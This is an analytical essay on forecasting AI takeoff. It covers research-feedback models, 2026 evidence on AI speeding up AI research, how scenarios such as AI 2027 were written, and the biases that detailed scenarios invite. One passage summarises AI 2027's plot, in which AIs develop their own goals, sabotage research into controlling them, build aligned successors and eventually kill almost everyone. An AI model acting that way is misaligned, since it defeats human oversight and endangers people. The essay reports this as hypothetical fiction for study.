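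The model treats research effort as taste multiplied by the number of experiments that a project can run. Software efficiency $S$ then grows according to the Jones equation, with ideas getting harder to find at a rate $\beta$. Suppose that the number of experiments stays fixed, and that each doubling of effective compute brings $m$ doublings of taste. The growth rate of software is then proportional to

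$$S^{m-\beta}.$$

Progress accelerates through taste alone if $m$ is greater than $\beta$. Here, $m$ has the same role as $\lambda$ in the simpler equation.

With Lifland's settings, this happened in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the acceleration was at least as sharp as in the model behind AI 2027. Many of the other simulations still reached superintelligence quickly because the project kept getting more chips. The median simulation took five years to go from the automated coder to superintelligence. The new model gives slower takeoffs than the old one mainly because of a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.

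Kokotajlo called it the best model of its kind but trusted it less for takeoff than for timelines. He didn't expect much new evidence about takeoff speeds during 2026, and thought that disputes over how to build the model mattered more than better estimates of its parameters. METR, which had criticised the model's sensitivity to a single parameter, suggested that direct measures of AI's effect on research would allow much narrower forecasts than measures of the length of tasks AI can do. A 2026 version of the AI Futures Model lets users base the date of the automated coder on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. That could make the start of takeoff easier to forecast, but forecasting the rest of takeoff still requires estimates of $m$ and $\beta$.

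### Evidence from 2026

The simple feedback equation assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether AI is improving research that much. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In past data, each doubling of computing power raised the score by about 4.5 points, and they assumed that a doubling of software efficiency does the same. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 1, the loop can sustain acceleration without more people or chips only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which is about 15% per point.

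When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even if the staff were right, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point, or about 48% for each doubling of software efficiency. The feedback loop's strength would then be about 0.56, where 1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

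Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI probably hasn't reached that point, though the loop seems to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result reverses if software efficiency has been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, because the threshold then falls from 15% per point to about 7%, which is below the staff's estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing faster than the paper assumed, which would raise the threshold.

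Other measures of AI's help with research vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though that doesn't mean they made eight times as much progress.

Tests of whole tasks give a better idea of what AI still can't do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

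AI has been less impressive at finding improvements on its own. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, though METR considers that estimate very uncertain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. If AI contributes this way, its first improvements are weak evidence of how far it could go alone.

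The strongest evidence of a speed-up is an 11-week study inside Anthropic, whose results METR published in November 2026. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on abilities that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Test scores, including those of three unreleased models, had started rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause, and thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the change but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

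Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders can't check it. Salvaggio (2026) adds in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to treat the 80% figure cautiously, but they are weaker objections to the finding that progress sped up, which METR based partly on test scores.

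Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling overall progress would require a larger speed-up in research itself. AI assistance doesn't directly give a company more chips or data. If half of past progress came from software and half from computing power, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Research effort would have to rise even more if $\lambda$ is below 1.

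But progress at twice the old speed doesn't mean that an intelligence explosion has begun. Suppose that the number of people and chips keeps growing at a steady rate, and that the feedback loop has a constant strength $G$ below 1. Software progress then settles at

$$\frac{1}{1-G}$$

times the speed it would have without feedback. A loop of strength 0.5 doubles the speed, and one of strength 0.56, the value implied by the September calibration, multiplies it by about 2.3. In neither case does progress keep accelerating. The neutron level in Fermi's reactor rose and levelled off in the same way while $k$ was still below 1.

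If the loop is still getting stronger, the same formula implies that each further step has a larger effect. Raising $G$ from 0.5 to 0.75 would double the speed again, and at 1 the speed would never level off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against the view that a shortage of chips is already holding research back, but the evidence comes from a company whose supply of chips was still growing. To estimate how strong the loop would be without that growth, researchers need to know how AI companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any of these companies spends on running agents.

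## How an explicit takeoff scenario is written

Someone writing a takeoff scenario has to choose one value for an uncertain quantity, such as how strongly better software speeds up research, then put dates on the consequences and decide what companies and governments do about them. Someone building a takeoff model can instead try a range of values and report how often each outcome occurs.

### Four kinds of scenario

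A best-guess trajectory is an attempt to describe what will happen. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) claimed only that he knew of no other trajectory with as much detail that seemed clearly more plausible to him. The claim compares his scenario with alternatives but does not give its probability. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he similarly said that events were extremely unlikely to follow the exact story of AI 2027, but that he expected broad similarities.

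In scenario planning, which the oil company Shell made famous, an organisation tests its decisions against each of several contrasting futures, called a planning set. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), is a planning set of five futures. It gives no likelihoods, so having five futures doesn't imply that each has a 20% chance.

A vignette is a concrete illustration of an abstract idea, such as people gradually losing control of AI. At most, it shows that the idea could come true. Kokotajlo thought Christiano's short "tales of doom" had helped people in this way, though they contained almost no dates or numbers.

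A recommended path describes what people ought to do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". The project considers the plan plausible enough to aim for, which is compatible with thinking it probably won't happen.

These differences determine what would count as a failure for each scenario. If AI progress stalls before 2030, AI 2027 will have been wrong about takeoff, but the British set will not, because two of its five futures describe a slowdown. If governments ignore AI 2040, that would not show it was wrong.

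### Writing forwards from the present

For *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way to 2026. If $h_1,h_2,\dots,h_n$ are the events of successive years, the probability of the whole story is

$$P(h_1,\dots,h_n)=P(h_1)\,P(h_2\mid h_1)\cdots P(h_n\mid h_1,\dots,h_{n-1}).$$

The probability of a year-by-year scenario is the product of the probabilities of each year's events, given everything before them. The writer only has to think about one year at a time, but the product soon becomes tiny, even if each year seems plausible.

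Kokotajlo contrasted this with most fiction, whose writers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. Working forwards makes it harder to steer a story, but not impossible, because a writer who already expects a takeoff will find it easier to think of steps that lead to one.

The story begins with chatbots that are fun but erratic, more than a year before ChatGPT. In 2023 companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model, and people are far more excited about the products than their abilities justify. The excitement fades in 2024, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. In 2025 AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and developers get better results by letting models work for longer before they answer. By 2026 AI assistants do useful paid work and hundreds of millions of people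 talk to chatbots, but the world economy isn't growing any faster. AI-written propaganda has helped to split the internet into territories with different official opinions.

Some of these steps extend trends. By 2025 in the story, training a giant model takes a tenth of the computing power it took in 2020, and computing power costs a tenth as much, so a model that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million. Kokotajlo adapted these rates from Cotra's 2020 forecast. He found other steps by asking how people would react. Once he had given everyone a chatbot, he realized that users would ask it about its feelings, that companies would train it to give bland answers, and that users would then complain that it was boring. He told jasmi.news that he would never have thought about this if he hadn't been going year by year. But he admitted in *What 2026 looks like* that he had sometimes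 kept a step he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one.

The post grew out of a workshop that Kokotajlo organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) planned for participants to write plausible futures, criticise the implausible parts of one another's, revise them and repeat. One of his sample objections was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" He recalls that some people wrote dated timelines and others wrote short stories about a character's day in 2035.

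Criticism continued after he published the post. Grace pointed out that he had exaggerated how many Americans got their news from social media, since many people over 40 still relied on television, radio and newspapers. He added her correction to the text. The error mattered because his account of propaganda depended on how many people it could reach.

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes the same cycle of drafting and criticism, which ends when objections to a story's realism subside. That can happen because the story is realistic, or because the critics share the author's assumptions. The project also had no systematic way of selecting an unbiased set of stories, so even if most of them ended in disaster, that would be weak evidence of how likely disaster is.

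Kokotajlo stopped at 2026 because he found the next part difficult to write. In his unfinished draft, AI took over in 2027, although his median date for advanced AI was then about 2029. He later suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to take more than twenty years had found the published story about right. He thought they had missed what it implied, and asked them to name an ability that AI would need to speed up its own research but still lacked, even in weak form, at the end of the story. The challenge is fair, because someone who accepts the story up to 2026 but rejects the sequel should be able to say what would prevent it.

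*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a later exercise in which participants wrote five stages leading to superintelligence and then met in groups of three. They asked one another what date they would forecast for superintelligence if a colleague's story had already come true up to a given stage.

### The making of AI 2027

*What 2026 looks like* took Kokotajlo about two months of half-time work. He estimates that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, and in December the team finished the draft that became the published version. More than a hundred people commented on it, including congressional staff and think-tank researchers. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote it several times to make it more engaging.

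The team again worked forwards, one period at a time. For 2025 and 2026 they relied heavily on straight-line extrapolations of computing power, algorithmic progress and test scores. In the scenario, AI starts to have a large effect on AI research in 2027, so from that year they projected faster progress than those trends implied. AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much less certain from then on.

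When the authors reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games, in which each player takes a role and pursues its interests. In one game, a player proposed using highly capable AI to build a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese leaders could then test each other's officials every day for cheating on a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to reach. The president also used the device to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors. The game was useful for exploring what might follow from the invention, but the players only guessed that AI could produce it. The authors took ideas from the games and wrote their own plot.

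Kokotajlo and his coauthors had no model for the politics in AI 2027. According to Kokotajlo, an early draft had California pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The bill failed, and the published scenario has no meaningful regulation. To choose the winner of the 2028 presidential election, they asked people in Washington, who didn't know either, and settled on JD Vance as the best guess.

Some of the supporting forecasts shaped the story less than readers might assume. Lifland told AXRP that the forecasts of computing power came early and went more or less straight into the story. For the AIs' goals, the authors listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. But they finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when moving the story to 2028 or making its takeoff half as fast would have meant a lot of rewriting. The *Takeoff Forecast* influenced the spacing of the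 milestones, but otherwise the authors mainly used these two forecasts to explain dates they had already chosen, so the forecasts don't independently confirm the story.

Lifland also described a difficulty with choosing the likeliest event at every step. Suppose that each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. The writer should leave it out every time, because it is always 97% likely not to happen. Yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is

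$$1-0.97^{24}\approx 52\%.$$

A scenario in which only likely things happen each month would probably be less eventful than the real future. Lifland thinks AI 2027 may have had too few surprises, though he knew critics could easily attack any particular surprise.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story's measure of takeoff is the "AI R&D progress multiplier". In early 2026, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, a multiplier of 1.5. By January 2027 the newest model, Agent-2, has raised the multiplier to 3, and Agent-4 raises it to 50 later that year. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. With computing power growing as before, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress about 25% faster.

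A large multiplier may not last long. In the paper's example, human researchers would halve the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4 every year and hit hard limits after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and they would hit the same limits in 18 to 37 days.

In the scenario, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments at the start of 2027, but it only matches an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile at deciding what to study. China steals Agent-2 in February, which keeps the race close even though China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power. OpenBrain then automates its coding and the rest of its research, which sets off an intelligence explosion. By the time OpenBrain has Agent-4, its Chinese rival is only two months behind.

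Meanwhile, the AIs have developed their own goals, and OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging research into how to control them. Someone quits and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of government officials and company leaders then votes on whether to keep racing or slow down, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the AIs build successors that share their goals and become superintelligent. People depend on them more and more, and in 2028 robots begin to build more robots. The United States and China agree to hand power to a merged AI that is supposed to serve both countries, but neither of the original AIs was loyal to its country. In 2030 the merged AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer design, which happens to work. The two countries make a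 similar deal, but this time the American AI is loyal to its makers.

Lifland and his coauthors considered the race ending more likely. Lifland says they wrote the other ending partly to find out what success would require, and partly so that readers wouldn't think they were certain of disaster. They had wanted an ending in which people took longer than a few months to make AI safe, but they couldn't find a realistic way for the two governments to allow that much time. Their failure reflects how hard the problem looked to them, but it doesn't show that no such path existed. Their next large scenario describes a ten-year delay.

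According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the date by which he thought it as likely as not) was 2027 when the project began, but had moved to 2028 by publication. The other authors' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The authors kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

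The most likely year for takeoff can easily come before the median year. For example, a forecaster might give takeoff a 12% chance of happening by the end of 2026, 22% in 2027 and 18% in 2028, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2028, when the total probability passes 50%.

The authors also disagreed about speed. AI 2027 calls its pace through 2027 roughly their median guess, but says that progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so a year of the story's progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Alexander wrote that some of the team, including him, expected slower automation, and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that things go at least that fast. The "best guess" is therefore a compromise between several people's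 forecasts, centred on Kokotajlo's dates.

### Sets of futures for planning

A set of planning scenarios usually starts from a list of uncertainties instead of the present day. For its first set, in 2023, GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertain factors, including AI's capabilities and relations between countries. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. The researchers removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

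The June 2026 update uses six factors and again has five futures. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and continues at roughly its present pace in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and companies neglect safety as they race one another. All five leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and ask what would change.

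GO-Science focused on outcomes in 2030 because an account of individual models would soon be out of date. Take-Off will therefore stay current longer than AI 2027, but it is harder to check before 2030. A department can use it to test whether its plans would work in a takeoff, but it is much less useful for telling whether a takeoff has begun.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers ruled out some of these, including the 128 in which the United States and China escalate their AI race without AI that can automate research. They grouped the rest into about ten types and eventually published five futures.

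They left out some combinations that they considered plausible. One was a world where powerful AI models are freely available but nobody misuses them on a large scale, which they thought less relevant to policymakers than a world with misuse. They also dropped a question about whether AI would go from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, because they saw it mainly as a cause of other items on the list. Readers therefore can't judge how likely a takeoff is from the share of published scenarios that include it.

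*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells its five stories year by year, with alternative endings. The stories include a rapid takeoff through self-improving AI and a future in which a few companies dominate. In The Plateau, progress slows until the leading company bets on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the run disappoints and investors pull out. In the other, it succeeds, competitors copy the method, and hackers get hold of a powerful model. The ending depends on a technical result that nobody in the story can choose, whereas the ending of AI 2027 depends on a vote. Policymakers can try to influence a vote, but they can only prepare for both possible results of a training run.

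A set of scenarios also helps protect its users from becoming attached to one story. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners are more likely to cling to their first estimate of a risk when they work from a single scenario. AI 2027's two endings offer less of this protection than a planning set because they share one takeoff up to the vote.

### What writing everything out reveals

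In AI 2040, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it for ten years. The AI Futures Project wrote this as a story partly to test its own advice. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes things better. People who try often discover that a step is missing. For example, "Beat China to advanced AI" leaves out what the winner does next. If the winner has a year's lead, the writer has to decide whether it sabotages its rival, sells it the technology, or simply enjoys the economic growth until the rival catches up.

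Writing a scenario can also expose a bad historical analogy. Past automation destroyed some jobs and created others, so governments might plan to retrain workers displaced by AI. A scenario writer has to specify which jobs those workers find and in what year, then estimate how many such jobs there are and how long AI researchers will take to automate them too. The analogy with earlier technologies fails if AI can learn the new jobs as fast as people can, which is easy to miss in a general argument about automation.

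Other actors may also respond in ways that spoil a plan. The AI Futures Project suggests checking whether each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. While at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario in which one company pulls ahead and starts an intelligence explosion. He realised that the companies just behind it would then have a reason to demand safety rules. One reader objected that governments, and the Trump administration in particular, often act on ego or whim instead of interest. The AI Futures Project accepts that actors don't always pursue their interests, but wants a writer who relies on this to explain why the actor would behave that way.

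The most useful discovery the group reports came from two parts of AI 2040 that didn't fit together. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had fully automated coding, but a reliable agreement would need ways to check that neither side was cheating, and much of the technology for that didn't exist. The group added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology and also changed its real-world policy priorities.

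Readers can also check the numbers. One noticed that a footnote in AI 2040 gave the growth of the world economy during the 2030s as "200x orders of magnitude". The intended figure was presumably 200-fold, since in the same footnote the average person becomes about 200 times richer. Even at that rate, the economy would double roughly every 16 months for a decade, despite strict limits on AI. Another reader asked why governments that thought AI so dangerous would leave it in private hands, and complained that the scenario never considers nationalising the companies.

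Passing all these checks doesn't make a plan good or a forecast likely. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client should insist on seeing one, but shouldn't award the contract just because it exists. Kokotajlo's standard was that no equally detailed story should be clearly more plausible, which is only demanding if other detailed stories exist. After AI 2027, his team held a contest to encourage people to write more scenarios. It attracted about fifteen entries, most of which he thought were poor.

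## How a detailed scenario can mislead

Every detail in a scenario gives critics something to check, but it also makes the whole story less likely to come true. Under the conjunction rule, two events can't be more probable together than either is alone:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(B).$$

Suppose that a takeoff story has eight steps, starting with automated coding and ending with robots that build robots. If each step is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of $0.9^8$, or about 43%. If each is 80% likely, the probability falls to about 17%. A reader can therefore find every step convincing even though, by their own estimates, the whole story probably won't happen.

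This arithmetic covers only one path to a takeoff, and other paths may also lead to one. A forecaster can therefore go wrong by believing a scenario because it is coherent, or by dismissing the possibility of a takeoff because one scenario is unlikely.

### Why added detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked people in 1982 to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some judged an outcome alone, and others judged it together with a possible cause. The first row of the table comes from 245 Canadian students. The other rows come from 115 participants in a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

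| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

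The professionals gave an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break more than three times the probability of the break alone, although the break could also have happened without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than how likely the two are together. An invasion might well have ended diplomatic relations, and this high conditional probability raised the estimate for the two events together. People can make the same mistake with takeoff stories. Superintelligence may be likely within a year of fully automated research, but the probability of both also depends on how likely the research is to be automated.

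Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude by likelihood. They thought it more likely that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee at all. Scenarios often include motives, as when OpenBrain keeps racing because its Chinese rival is two months behind.

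One objection to the forecasting experiment is that different people judged the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the analysts who saw only the diplomatic break hadn't thought of Poland, and the others learned of a real danger from the version they read. If so, the mistake was a lack of imagination, which a good scenario helps to correct. But a reader who learns of a new route to an outcome should raise their estimate of the outcome by at least as much as they raise their estimate of the story.

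The objection also doesn't explain the results when the same people answered both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which can't be larger because it is part of the first. Among more advanced students who had taken statistics courses, 28% made the mistake.

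Rewording the question made the error less common. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% of students made the error, and the share fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. These results partly support him, though some students still made the error.

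A takeoff forecaster can use this technique by imagining 100 futures that start from today's situation, then asking in how many a company automates its coding by 2028, and in how many of those China also steals the model. The second number can't be larger than the first, and the wording makes that hard to miss. It doesn't help the forecaster decide what the first number should be. The experiments also don't show how often people doing ordinary forecasting rate a detailed scenario as more likely than one of its parts, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to provoke that mistake.

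### Imagining one future, or several

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without an argument for it. Earlier researchers had found that people who explained a hypothetical event came to expect it more, and attributed this to the explaining. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, suspected that imagining the event was enough. In his first experiment, 97 undergraduates imagined the result of the coming US presidential election. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. The Carter group thought a Carter victory more likely than the Ford group did.

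Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. A later paper, *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, reports results consistent with this. Mock jurors read about a murder case in which the defendant claimed that his DNA matched the evidence by coincidence. They gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

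Neither study used anything as long as AI 2027, so they don't show how much a full scenario changes its readers' minds. But they do suggest that a slow takeoff may seem less likely to the public simply because it is harder to picture. A fast takeoff makes a gripping story, while few people have read a month-by-month account of gradual change, such as hospitals slowly revising their procedures.

Imagining several futures instead of one can cause a different error. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. When the experts broke broad possibilities into specific ones and thought about how each might come about, they found more of them plausible. They raised the probabilities of some futures without lowering the others enough, so their totals rose above 100%.

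The effect was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and doubt any single theory. Foxes were usually better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. But in these exercises, foxes' open-mindedness hurt their judgment because they could see how almost any story might come true. Hedgehogs dismissed more of the stories and kept their probabilities more consistent.

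Scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100% doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff and three other futures 25% each, then splits the fast takeoff into three vivid stories and gives each story 20%. The total is now 135%. Dividing everything by 1.35 brings the total to 100%, but a fast takeoff has risen from 25% to 44% only because the forecaster told more stories about it.

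Detailed scenarios still have advantages over asking experts for a date. In *Claim*, a defence of scenario planning for AI, VipulNaik (2014) argued that writing scenarios forces experts to think about how different issues affect one another, whereas a quick survey can produce precise numbers with little thought behind them. He conceded that writers "may fall into their own make-believe world". Tetlock's results suggest using scenarios to find possibilities, then assigning probabilities to all the possibilities together, including those that no scenario describes.

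### The multiple-stage fallacy

The conjunction rule can also make a likely event look almost impossible. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster lists many stages that an outcome seems to require, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies the probabilities. The result is too low if the forecaster underestimates the probability of each stage, or if the outcome can happen without some of the stages.

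Yudkowsky's best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which produced an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't show that the estimate was wrong, but the method had a weakness. A candidate who had already survived five stages would be much stronger than Trump appeared in August, so his chance of surviving the sixth should have been better than even.

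In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made a similar calculation about AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got 0.4%. The conditions included finding the right algorithms (60%), making AI cheap enough to run (16%), building cheap and capable robots (60%), and avoiding a war that derails progress (70%). They meant each probability to be conditional on the earlier conditions being met, but it is hard to imagine a world where several have been met, with all the investment that would follow, and estimate the next probability in that world. The 0.4% also isn't an estimate of the chance of takeoff, because their definition of transformative AI required robots and a takeoff in AI research might not.

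A low product isn't a mistake in itself. If every stage really is necessary and each conditional probability is right, then so is the answer. To find out whether a forecaster has ignored other routes, write $S$ for the story and $O$ for its outcome:

$$P(O)=P(S)+P(\text{not }S)\,P(O\mid\text{not }S).$$

If a scenario has eight steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has a 17% chance of happening. If the outcome still has a 30% chance when at least one step fails, its total probability is about 42%. In AI 2027, for instance, China's theft of Agent-2 keeps the race close, but an intelligence explosion could happen without the theft. It would be much harder to get one without AI that can do AI research.

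Another test is to change the number of steps the story is divided into. A forecaster who gives 80% to any step that sounds plausible will put a four-step story at 41% and the same story in eight steps at 17%. If the estimate changes only because someone split each step in two, the difference comes from the forecaster's habit of assigning 80%, not from a view about AI. It also helps to estimate the outcome directly and work backwards. Someone who thinks an eight-step outcome is 50% likely, and that no other route leads to it, is implicitly giving the steps an average probability of about 92%. They can then look for steps that don't warrant that much confidence.

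Readers can make the opposite mistake when an editor cuts a detail. If a takeoff seems less likely to them without the spy story, even though the takeoff never depended on it, the story had persuaded them more than it should have.

### The models behind AI 2027

AI 2027 came with charts, computer simulations and long technical supplements, and few people would have taken it for a serious forecast if it had been only a story. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), written by a pseudonymous computational physicist, examines the *Timelines Forecast* and its code. It doesn't cover the *Takeoff Forecast*, so it concerns when takeoff might begin, not how fast it would go.

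The simpler of the supplement's two methods extended METR's measure of task length, using the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The forecasters gave roughly 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so all the doublings together take

$$\frac{4.5\text{ months}}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months}.$$

On the curve, AI can do tasks of infinite length after less than four years, and the date is the same whatever task length the curve starts from. When a Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

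titotal accepted that such a curve might be a reasonable approximation for a short period, but wanted evidence for it. Lifland's main argument, which he gave to AXRP, is that a person who can already do a hundred-year task needs few new skills to do a five-hundred-year one. Going from one minute to five may require many more. He also expects that AI will eventually do better than people at tasks of every length, in which case its time horizon would be infinite. titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier in this way, since a year-long job often needs years of experience and offers AI far fewer examples to learn from.

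titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a few months. Eleven points are too few to determine which curve is right. titotal then drew six curves, without endorsing any, that someone could defend with plausible arguments about which data to ignore. Their predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

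The forecasters preferred their second method, which began with RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. The supplement showed a curve fitted to AI scores on the test and the date when the curve predicted AI would match the best human. The simulation instead used a range of dates that each forecaster chose by judgement, and these ranges differed considerably from the curve's prediction. titotal first criticised the supplement for leaving out the ranges, then found them in a table and apologised, but still thought the text was misleading.

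The most embarrassing problem was a graph in AI 2027 that showed METR's data with a rising curve. The curve seemed to be the forecast, and Kokotajlo and Alexander later shared versions of the graph to show that new AI models were keeping to the predicted path. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the timelines model hadn't produced the curve, which he had meant only as a rough illustration of the model. According to the caption, each doubling took 15% less time than the last, but the model used 10%. The original graph also plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and omitted the two earliest AI systems, whose inclusion would have made the fit look worse. When Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it didn't represent them.

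Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but they didn't accept that the model was worthless. Lifland argued that much of what matters for AI's future has no data yet, so a forecaster must either estimate it by judgement or leave it out. The revised model, with medians of 2029 and 2030, still gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland thought the chance would be above 10% even without the accelerating curve, if the model's other assumptions were right.

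He also called the model the least bad one available and challenged critics to build a better one. That is a good reason to publish it, but it doesn't make the model reliable. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. This objection may be fair, since a trend can change for reasons that don't show up in past data. But a model that is less constrained by past data depends more on the settings its builders chose.

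### What the story owed to the models

titotal suspected that AI 2027 spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. Nearly a million people visited its website within a few weeks. Many of them would have seen the charts without reading the code, and could easily have thought that the models had produced the story's dates. In fact, the dates came first and rested largely on the authors' judgement.

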